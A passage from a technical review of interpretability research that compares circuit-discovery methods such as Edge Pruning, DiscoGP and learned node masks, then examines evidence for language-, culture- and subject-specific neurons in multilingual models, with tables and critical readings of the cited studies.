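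The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and random sets of edges of the same sizes would usually share none. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains a large part of the performance in both settings. The evidence is stronger for instructions than for examples. Assuming that guessing gets half the answers right, the shared edges keep 70% of the full model's above-chance accuracy with an instruction but only 46% with examples.

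The overlap, measured by intersection over union, is 0.35. Repeated searches for the same GPT-2 task overlapped by only about 0.5–0.7, so this figure should not be judged against a maximum of 1. Repeating the CodeLlama search with the same kind of prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

Edge Pruning can also reveal separate mechanisms within one task. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on several number sequences cut into pieces and mixed together. A label before each piece marks which sequence is resuming. The model needs the label to predict each piece's first entry, but it can predict the second from the first and the earlier pieces. Edge Pruning found completely distinct circuits for the two predictions. The model also learned to predict the second entry well before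 the first, which further suggests two mechanisms.

### Masking weights and edges together

None of these circuits does its task alone. In CodeLlama, the other 99.96% of the edges still deliver values from a counterfactual prompt, which may supply much of what the circuit needs. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, argue that a circuit is hardly worth finding if it cannot work by itself. The paper is the published version of their work on DiscoGP, which learns Gumbel-sigmoid masks over weights and edges together. They call the result a sheaf, a set of edges and weights that does the task when everything else is set to zero. DiscoGP's loss combines the sufficiency and necessity terms with a density penalty. The necessity term, which they call the completeness loss, pushes the complement towards guessing.

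Masking weights and edges together produces a simpler circuit than masking weights alone. In the 2024 version of their work, Yu and colleagues found that a weight mask for the recipient task kept only 1.9% of GPT-2's weights but left 94% of its nodes in use, because a node drops out only when all its weights are masked. The joint mask kept 1.8% of the weights, 2.0% of the edges and 17% of the nodes.

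The next table gives accuracy in percent when everything outside the selected set is set to zero. The agreement task tests whether the model gives the right form of an irregular noun after words like "this". Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and almost 0% on the facts.

| Method | Recipient | Agreement | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6 | 62.7 | 1.0 |
| EAP | 58.3 | 60.0 | 0.9 |
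| Edge masks | 100 | 67.1 | 90.4 |
| Weight masks | 98.4 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| DiscoGP | 100 | 95.8 | 93.1 |

DiscoGP kept 0.2–2.8% of the weights and 1.7–2.9% of the edges on these tasks. The scores for facts were measured on the examples used in the search, so they are weaker evidence than the scores in the other two columns. Without the sheaf, accuracy fell to about chance.

The ACDC and EAP circuits for recipients and facts fail in isolation, but on four of the six agreement tasks, ACDC's circuits scored 81–85% and EAP's scored 84–95%. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that earlier circuits fail in isolation is therefore too general. ACDC and EAP also select edges with replacement values in place, not zeros, so they aren't designed to find circuits that pass a test with zeros. As in the dispute over zero ablation, the failures show that these circuits rely on values from the rest of the model,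 not that they contain the wrong edges.

A comparison with mean ablation would help separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues report that ACDC still scores only 51.6% on the recipient task under mean ablation, compared with 100% for DiscoGP. But the ACDC figures may contain an error. The accuracy and edge density are identical to those from the zero-ablation test, and the other two figures match ACDC's results on an agreement task.

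The edge-mask row also needs caution, because it is unclear which of two methods produced its figures. The 2025 paper attributes the row to Bhaskar and colleagues' method, but on the recipient task its accuracy, divergence and density match those reported in the 2024 version for DiscoGP with edges only.

The 2024 version also claimed that the model still performs adequately after removing circuits found by earlier methods. The later results offer little support for this, since removing ACDC's circuits left accuracy at or below about 52% on every two-choice task except one, where it was 67%.

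Yu and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they combined sheaves. They merged the masks for pairs of agreement tasks, keeping everything in either mask, and the merged networks scored 80–100% on both tasks. The two sheaves in each pair shared 15–21% of their combined edges but only 1–6% of their combined weights. The weights added by one mask could have interfered with the other task, but in these cases they mostly did not.

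### Masks from whole layers down to neurons

Haider and colleagues went back to masking nodes, partly because Edge Pruning has to store every component's output separately. Their method learns masks for attention blocks, feed-forward layers, heads and individual neurons in one search. If the mask for a layer is 0, all the neurons in that layer are off too.

On GPT-2 the search needed 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP. It took just under six minutes. Haider and colleagues list the same times for the other two methods as Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so the runs may not have used the same hardware. The method also worked on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU.

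| Task | Divergence, Edge Pruning | Divergence, node masks | Accuracy, Edge Pruning | Accuracy, node masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.169 | 0.466 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Pronoun | 0.070 | 0.337 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Later year | 0.044 | 0.048 | 97.0 | 99.2 |

The node masks are about as accurate as Edge Pruning but reproduce the full model's predictions less closely, especially on the first two tasks. However, they show which neurons are unnecessary for a task. For the recipient task, the search removed half the feed-forward layers and 74% of the neurons in the expanded lists. For the later-years task, it switched off layers 2–5 completely.

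Haider and colleagues emphasize that Edge Pruning removed none of these neurons, which is expected because it treats each feed-forward layer as a single node. They acknowledge that their own masks do not show which of the remaining nodes exchange information. They suggest combining the two approaches, and a trial that applied edge pruning to their circuits removed a further 3.6–3.7% of all edges.

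### How learned masks rank

Papers that introduce a method choose their own tests, so Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on the same terms. Its circuit track covers recipients, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, with four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. For a circuit C, the benchmark computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

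where N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is the logit difference between the right answer and the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averages its distance from 1 over the whole range.

The first three columns below give this average distance, where lower is better. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it, so higher is better.

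| Method | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen2.5, recipient | Qwen2.5, colours | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Ablating each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |

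EAP with integrated gradients was best on average. Uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method for learning a mask, was close behind on recipients but not on colours, and it needed too much memory for the two larger models. Node attribution did badly, probably because keeping one node adds all its outgoing edges to the circuit's size.

Directly ablating each edge came last on the known circuit, even though it should give better scores than estimating the effect. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict that of removing many. But learning a mask evaluates many edges together and still did not come first, so interactions between edges cannot be the whole explanation.

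The published comparison did not include Edge Pruning or DiscoGP. The benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation throughout, which favours methods that use it when searching for circuits.

Much of the later work has improved attribution. For example, the 2025 paper *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* keeps EAP but changes how it computes gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* takes the same approach.

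*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* combines the approaches by using attribution to narrow down the graph and then running edge pruning on what remains. The paper reports that this is 46% faster than the baseline methods, with no loss of faithfulness. The risk is that attribution discards an edge like the one into min(x, 2) above before the mask can test it.

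*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) differs from the MIB benchmark in its overall judgement, concluding that methods which optimize the whole set of edges tend to beat heuristic ones. It names DiscoGP as the method with the best reported performance. The disagreement is partly about what a circuit is for. DiscoGP searches for one small network that works when everything else is set to zero, while MIB favors edge rankings that give good circuits at every size when the removed edges take counterfactual values. Attribution is a good starting point for quickly ranking edges in a large model. Learned masks make more sense for finding one small circuit that has to work as a whole, if there is enough memory to train them.

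## Language-specific neurons in multilingual models

Languages are a convenient test case for localization because researchers have plenty of text in each one, software can identify the language of a model's output, and the tasks are clearly separated. Researchers can remove the neurons assigned to one language and test the model in every language. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each set of removed neurons and a column for each language tested. If every language had its own neurons, only the diagonal would show damage.

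A neuron is called language-specific if a scoring method assigns it to one language or a few. Most researchers who study these neurons score every neuron and remove the highest-scoring ones instead of learning a mask. The label alone does not show that removing a neuron selectively harms the languages it is assigned to.

### Three ways to score a neuron

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They fed a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron's activation was above zero. If p_k is that share of tokens for language k, they compute

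q_k = p_k / Σ p_j,

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k.

The first line makes the shares add up to 1. The second computes their entropy, which is low when one language accounts for most of the activity. A neuron active on 90%, 5% and 5% of tokens in three languages has a LAPE of −0.9 log 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log 0.05, or about 0.39. A neuron equally active in all three has the highest possible value, log 3, or about 1.10.

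| Active in language A | Active in language B | Active in language C | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 1.06 |

The third neuron scores as well as the first, although it is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore assign a neuron to a language only if its score is among the lowest 1% and p_k is above a threshold, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. This selected about 23,000 neurons in that model. English had 836 of them, and each of the six other languages had roughly 5,000–6,000. Some neurons were assigned to more than one language.

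Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, score a neuron by what happens when they switch it off. Their method is called Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection, or PLND. If h is the residual stream entering a layer, T(h) the stream leaving it, and T₋ₙ(h) the stream leaving it when neuron n is set to zero, then

importance of n = ‖T₋ₙ(h) − T(h)‖,

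which is the length of the change. For a feed-forward neuron, the change is its activation times its output weights. If the activation is 2 and the output weights are 3 and 4, removal shifts the stream by 6 and 8, a length of 10. All neurons in a layer can therefore receive scores at once, without any actual removals. PLND also covers attention, where it treats each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and approximates part of the calculation.

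A neuron belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language. This rule doesn't require the neuron to be unimportant in other languages, so a neuron that is important in every language could qualify for all of them.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treat each neuron as a language detector. They rank 3,000 texts in six languages by the neuron's average output and compute its average precision for the target language. If a ranking contained two French texts, in first and third place, precision would be 1/1 at the first French text and 2/3 at the second French text, so average precision would be 0.83. A random ranking of the 3,000 texts would score about 0.17, because one text in six is in the target language. They keep the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring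 neurons, since a neuron that is always least active on French can also be used to identify French.

The number of neurons that languages appear to share depends on the score used to select them. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, Kojima and colleagues found that any two languages in their study shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons, compared with about 18 expected by chance. But their method scores neurons by average precision, and a neuron that responded equally to Chinese and Japanese, and to nothing else, would score only about 0.5 for either, so the method tends to leave out shared neurons. LAPE can include them, and Tang and colleagues used it to find that about 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages and found that about three-quarters of the neurons for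 Swedish and Danish in Llama 3.1 8B were the same.

The 2024 studies found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers. Zhao and colleagues propose that early layers convert the input into a largely English-centred representation, middle layers work on the task, and late layers convert the result back. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports neurons that move representations between such stages. Only some of these neurons are specific to one language.

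Language-specific neurons are distributed differently in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found most of them in layers 17–28 of 32 and few in the early layers. *Decodable But Not Detachable* found a similar concentration in the final layers of instruction-tuned models, and suggests that instruction tuning merges input processing into the shared representation. Instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Gurgurov and colleagues saw the pattern in two models without it.

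### Removing one language's neurons

Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one language at a time. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, perplexity rose mainly in that language. Scoring neurons by their average activation instead of how often they were active separated the languages less cleanly, and removing Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. GPT-4 graded the 70-billion-weight model's written answers to translated questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The intact model's average grades ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese, and the table shows how much each removal changed them.

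| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
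| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were removed, while removing random neurons made almost no difference on average. Removing a language's neurons lowered its own score by an average of 1.39 points, but also lowered the other languages' scores by an average of 0.63. French lost nearly as much without the Spanish neurons (1.62 points) as without the French ones (1.69). Tang and colleagues call the effects on other languages' perplexity negligible, but the scores for written answers don't show such a clear separation between languages.

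Zhao and colleagues reported the largest drop in performance. They removed about 0.13% of the neurons, chosen as language-specific, from two models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, and tested them on summarizing news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the scores at 26.7 and 25.7.

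This shows that the chosen neurons matter, but it is weak evidence that they are specific to a language, because the comparison gives results only for the language whose neurons were removed. PLND could also have selected outlier neurons, which a small random set will rarely contain. The measure counts word sequences shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in the wrong language would score close to zero, although Zhao and colleagues say that the output was no longer meaningful. Another of their experiments gives better evidence of selectivity. Removing such neurons only from the layers that process the input left reading comprehension stable in English and lowered it by 14% in other languages.

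### Activity and need

A neuron can be active mainly on Vietnamese text without the model needing it for Vietnamese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore counts a set of neurons as language-specific only if removing it harms performance in the target language more than in the others. It finds candidates with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's output backwards and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. It then favors neurons whose contributions in the target language are unusually peaked, with a few very large values. Removal is used only to test the sets after they have been selected.

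Their measure, LangSpec-F1, combines selectivity with the size of the damage. Let Δ be the fall in the target language's score, Δ′ the largest fall in any other language, and S the target's original score. A rise counts as a fall of zero. Then

precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′),

recall = Δ / S,

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on a different multiple-choice test in each language. The random sets are the same size as the others.

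| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
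| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, Δ is 14.9 and Δ′ is 10.6, which gives a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47. Every question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Removing the Vietnamese neurons eliminated all the above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, but also about half of it in English and two-thirds in Chinese. Le and Li are therefore generous in describing the damage as selective but not exclusive.

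CRANE's Chinese neurons score lower than random ones, and removing them harmed English and Vietnamese more than Chinese, so the claim that CRANE consistently beats both alternatives is not quite right. The evidence that its English neurons are specific to English is also weak. When Le and Li removed them from the chat version of the model, the grade for written answers fell by 2.0 points in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese, so these neurons seem to support processing in general.

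Removing LAPE's neurons did less damage than removing random ones, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' results. Le and Li also had written answers graded, and removing LAPE's Chinese neurons from the chat version lowered the Chinese grade only from 6.83 to 6.73. So the conflict doesn't seem to arise just because a multiple-choice test might not need the neurons a model uses for writing. Tang and colleagues' graded answers came from a model ten times larger. For the smaller model, they reported a rise in perplexity, but a model can give lower probabilities to the words of a Wikipedia article and still answer questions about as well as before.

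### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that compares all the values a neuron takes. For each pair of languages, it computes the overlap between the two distributions,

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv,

where p_k(v) is the density of the activation value v in language k. If a neuron's values fall into three ranges with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one language, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in another, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

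For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between them is as small as possible, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neurons with the clearest splits. This can find a neuron that is always active but more strongly in French, which LAPE would miss. It can also find neurons shared by several languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93% of the neurons assigned to Chinese were also assigned to other languages, most often Japanese. Intervening on the 232 neurons assigned to exactly those two languages raised the loss per token by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, while intervening on the 27 neurons assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect.

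In the study's main result, intervening on neurons chosen by the distribution-aware method did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as intervening on those chosen by LAPE. The intervention replaced each neuron's value with its average over the other languages. The study reported zero ablation separately. The next table gives the rise in loss for the target language in Llama 3.1 8B. "New" refers to the distribution-aware method, counting only neurons assigned to a single language.

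| Language | Neurons, LAPE | Neurons, new | Zero, LAPE | Zero, new | Other languages' mean, LAPE | Other languages' mean, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.47 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.66 |
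| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 1.60 |

The new method's advantage in rise per neuron, averaged over the languages, is 4.9 when ablation replaces activations with the other languages' mean, but only about 2.4 when it replaces them with zeros. Under zero ablation, LAPE's larger sets do slightly more total damage than the new method's sets.

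Much of the difference comes from English. About 70% of the English neurons found by the new method have a negative average on English text, so they are nearly inactive in English and active in other languages. Zeroing them barely changes English processing, which depends on them staying inactive. Setting them to their average from other languages gives the model a false signal that the text is not English. In Li and Janson's terms, this damage is spoofing rather than deletion.

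The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the damage, though. As a control, the study moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the chosen neurons, so the chosen neurons carry a signal about the language. Moving them changed the loss on other languages by only 0.006.

In most current models, a feed-forward neuron's output is the product of a gate value and a second value, and LAPE uses only the gate value. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so the entropy of its sign carries almost no information. Choosing neurons by the product instead reduced LAPE's ratio of target-language damage to other-language damage from 22.8 to 4.5, while the new method's ratio fell from 274 to 194.

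### What the different tests measure

Before 2025, most of the evidence came from models such as Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. The studies also differ in what they did to the neurons and how they measured the effect.

| Method or study | Main models | Languages | Intervention | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 2, BLOOM | 7 | Zero | Perplexity, graded answers |
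| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna, Mistral | 4 in the summary test | Zero | Summaries |
| Kojima and colleagues | XGLM, BLOOM, Llama 2 | 6 | Typical value for the target language | Language of the output |
| Le and Li | Llama 2 | 3 | Zero | Multiple choice, graded answers |
| Distribution-aware method | Llama 3.1, SmolLM3 | 7 | Mean over other languages | Loss, reading, mathematics |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Mistral-Nemo, Aya Expanse | 21 | Zero for one language, addition for another | Language of the output, four tasks |

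These measures relate to three different claims about language-specific neurons: that they determine which language a model writes in, that they underlie its competence in the language, and that boosting them makes the model better at it. Researchers often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. But a model that answers a Chinese question correctly in English still understands Chinese, even though it no longer replies in the right language.

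### Choosing the output language

Kojima and colleagues fixed the 2,000 neurons for a language, the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring, at their typical values for that language and let each model write without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion weights. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it rose only from 15% to 36%, and for French only from 2% to 7%. The lowest-scoring neurons were important, since BLOOM wrote Chinese 90% of the time when the researchers fixed both groups but 1% of the time when they fixed only the highest-scoring neurons.

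Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make models answer six simple questions in a language other than the one used to ask them. They set the activations of the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the target language's average activations to the neurons for that language. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked in 55% of cases at the best setting. The success rate was 43% when they left the neurons for the question's language unchanged, and also 43% when they zeroed those neurons but replaced the target neurons' activations instead of adding to them. Languages that were probably rare in training were harder to produce.

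The results of only silencing languages are more revealing. Without its English neurons, Llama 3.1 answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With its French neurons silenced too, it answered mainly in Russian. It had evidently understood the questions well enough to answer them. In a similar example from Tang and colleagues, Llama 2 without its Simplified Chinese neurons used a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English to describe reaching the summit of Everest. Most of the intended meaning survived, although Tang and colleagues present the example as a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese.

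The distribution-aware study separates switching a model's output into English from switching it out of English. Setting 68 English neurons that are active on English text switched the output from other languages into English 96% of the time, but from English into another language only 15% of the time. Setting the neurons that are quiet on English switched the output out of English 75% of the time. LAPE's English neurons switched it into English 97% of the time, but out of English only 1% of the time.

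This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can steer the output language, but not that they are the only way to do so. The control is also often incomplete, as the weaker results for Llama 2 and for rare languages show.

### Carrying competence

If language-specific neurons held most of a model's competence in a language, disrupting them should severely impair reading and reasoning as well as writing. The distribution-aware study tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test on which the model averages 47%. Replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with their average from other languages lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points and left average accuracy in the other languages unchanged. The model lost 22% of its above-chance accuracy, so most of its reading ability survived. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 9.4 points.

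Replacing the activations of the neurons LAPE identified lowered the same two scores by 2.8 and 7.0 points. These neurons therefore have some relevance to competence, although Le and Li's results, which came from a different model and different replacement values, might suggest otherwise.

Some tests cannot separate competence from the choice of language. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) removed neurons from models specialized in mathematics and counted an answer as right only if the number was correct and the text was in the expected language. A model that solved a Thai problem in English would fail. Even so, removing the English-specific neurons had a negligible effect on performance in English. They identified only 46 such neurons, compared with an average of 613 for each other language. They suggest that English uses neurons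 shared with almost every language, so the method classifies them as general.

Their main experiment also counts against the idea that competence depends on language-specific neurons, because the model improved while the number of these neurons fell. Multilingual alignment trains a model to make its answers in other languages more like its answers in English. After alignment on Chinese and German, average accuracy in ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%, with large gains in some languages outside the training, such as Russian (59.2% to 71.2%). The trained languages lost an average of 37 language-specific neurons each and gained 232 shared with some of the other languages. The remaining languages lost 36 and gained 205. The method always selects the same share of all neurons, so a gain in one category can come partly at the expense of another, and the counts don't establish that the shared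 neurons caused the improvement.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, instead measured what is lost by how well a model's activations predict human brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French listening to *The Little Prince*, and trained a linear model to predict the brain activity from a language model's final layer. They then set different groups of weights to zero in six language models with about 7 to 14 billion weights each. One group contained the top 1% of weights that were important in all three languages, found with the same type of score as the core linguistic region described earlier. Each of the other groups contained the top 1% of weights that were especially important in one language.

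Removing the shared weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. English and French lesions affected each other's predictions more than Chinese ones. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a shared backbone with some specialization built into it.

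The smaller, language-matched effects are more informative than the effect of removing the shared weights, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state would predict almost anything poorly. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare the lesion with a random one, but propose a stricter control that would match the overall loss of performance. Predicting brain activity also differs from understanding a language. Still, like the reading tests, the study suggests that whatever is specific to one language is a modest part of what the model uses for it.

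### Boosting a language

The claim that stronger activity in language-specific neurons means better performance has the weakest support. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether these neurons help a model apply in one language what it has learned in another. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, overwriting the neurons' activations or fine-tuning the neurons brought limited improvement in judging whether one sentence follows from another and in answering questions about a text.

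Gurgurov and colleagues report better results and attribute them to a wider range of languages, to adding activations instead of overwriting them, and to testing without any training on the tasks. For most pairs of languages, they found modest gains of up to 10–20% or no effect. Activating neurons for the test language or a related one usually helped.

Part of this gain may again come from the output language. The improvements were more consistent in translation and question answering, where the model has to write in the right language, than in the two tasks where it only has to choose an option, as one would expect if the intervention mainly stopped the model from drifting into another language. Hindi and Urdu also improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any language, which is hard to explain as added competence in those two. Comparing only answers already in the right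 language would show how much improvement remains without this effect.

Language-specific neurons can also be trained instead of boosted. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only these neurons on 400 documents and report average gains of 3.6% for languages with plenty of training text and 2.3% for those with little. These gains don't necessarily conflict with Mondal and colleagues' results, because learning from text in the target language is easier than transferring a skill from another language. The evidence that the chosen neurons matter would be stronger if training an equally large random set produced smaller gains.

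If cross-lingual transfer depends on what languages have in common, neurons specific to one language are an unlikely place to find it. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) follows up on Mondal and colleagues' negative result by investigating whether neurons shared between languages can aid transfer instead. In Zhang and colleagues' alignment experiment, the number of shared neurons grew as performance on untrained languages improved. This gives some reason to expect that shared neurons can aid transfer, but the experiment did not test this by intervening on them.

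## Neurons and attention heads for domains, cultures and kinds of task

Chinese and English text share few tokens, so a model would plausibly process them with partly different neurons. Biology and physics questions in English share their grammar and most of their words, so it is less obvious that removing neurons could impair one subject without impairing the other. The same doubt applies to cultures and to skills such as arithmetic and reasoning about other minds.

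### Culture and language

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), Namazifard and Galke adapted LAPE, the entropy score for language-specific neurons, to find culture-specific ones. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text from six cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values, poems and slang. They selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one culture or a few.

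Each culture is paired with a different language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian), so many of these neurons could be responding to the language instead of the culture. To filter them out, the researchers applied LAPE to Wikipedia text and removed each language's neurons from those of the matching culture. On average across four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and the researchers call these pure culture neurons.

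They zeroed each set and measured the change in perplexity on held-out text from all six cultures. Removing one culture's neurons mainly raised perplexity on that culture's text, and removing random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the pure culture neurons did 76.3% as much damage as removing all the culture neurons. The effects of separate removals need not add up, so removing only the other culture neurons could do more than 23.7% as much damage.

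The subtraction also leaves some language neurons among those counted as pure culture. These include Persian neurons just outside LAPE's lowest 1% and neurons that respond to colloquial or poetic Persian but rarely to the Persian of Wikipedia. Removing such a neuron would make Persian proverbs harder for a model to predict even if it still knew as much about Persian customs. Asking about those customs in English, or comparing German and Austrian text, would separate culture from language better than measuring perplexity on this dataset.

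### Subjects that a classifier can identify

*Decodable But Not Detachable* compares two ways of dividing up text in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. One division consists of English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. The other consists of four groups of subjects, all in English: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. If M_d is a neuron's average absolute activity on domain d, its share for that domain is

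share_d = M_d / Σ M_k.

A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each of the four domains. Depending on the model, 0.65–1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for one language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% for a subject.

The study then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain. It spared the most active 0.1% overall so that zeroing outliers would not damage performance in every domain. The table gives the range of average damage across the three models, after subtracting the damage from a random mask of the same size.

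| Domains | Measure | Damage to the target | Damage to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages and code | Rise in loss per token | 1.82 to 3.37 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
| Subjects | Fall in accuracy | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

Removing Mistral 7B's Chinese neurons raised its loss by 8.58 on Chinese and 0.01 on English. The paper exaggerates when it describes the subject results as flat, since the target subject lost up to 2.4 times as much as the others. But removing the neurons for elementary science harmed performance on all four subjects, and no model was consistently harmed most on the subject whose neurons were removed. The language results are also measured by loss and the subject results by a multiple-choice test, which can miss damage that would show up in the loss.

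The neuron sets for different subjects hardly overlapped, with an intersection over union of at most 0.016. Ranking neurons by share almost guarantees this, because a neuron with a high share for one subject must have low shares for the rest. The low overlap is therefore no evidence that the sets have separate functions.

A linear classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. A classifier can do this by combining small differences across many neurons. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have an average activity of 1.0 on biology and 1.1 on physics, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. One neuron identifies the subject correctly only 52% of the time, and physics accounts for only 52% of its average activity across the two subjects. The sum of all 1,000 identifies the subject correctly 94% of the time.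 But because every neuron is active on both subjects, there may be no set of neurons whose removal would impair one subject and spare the other.

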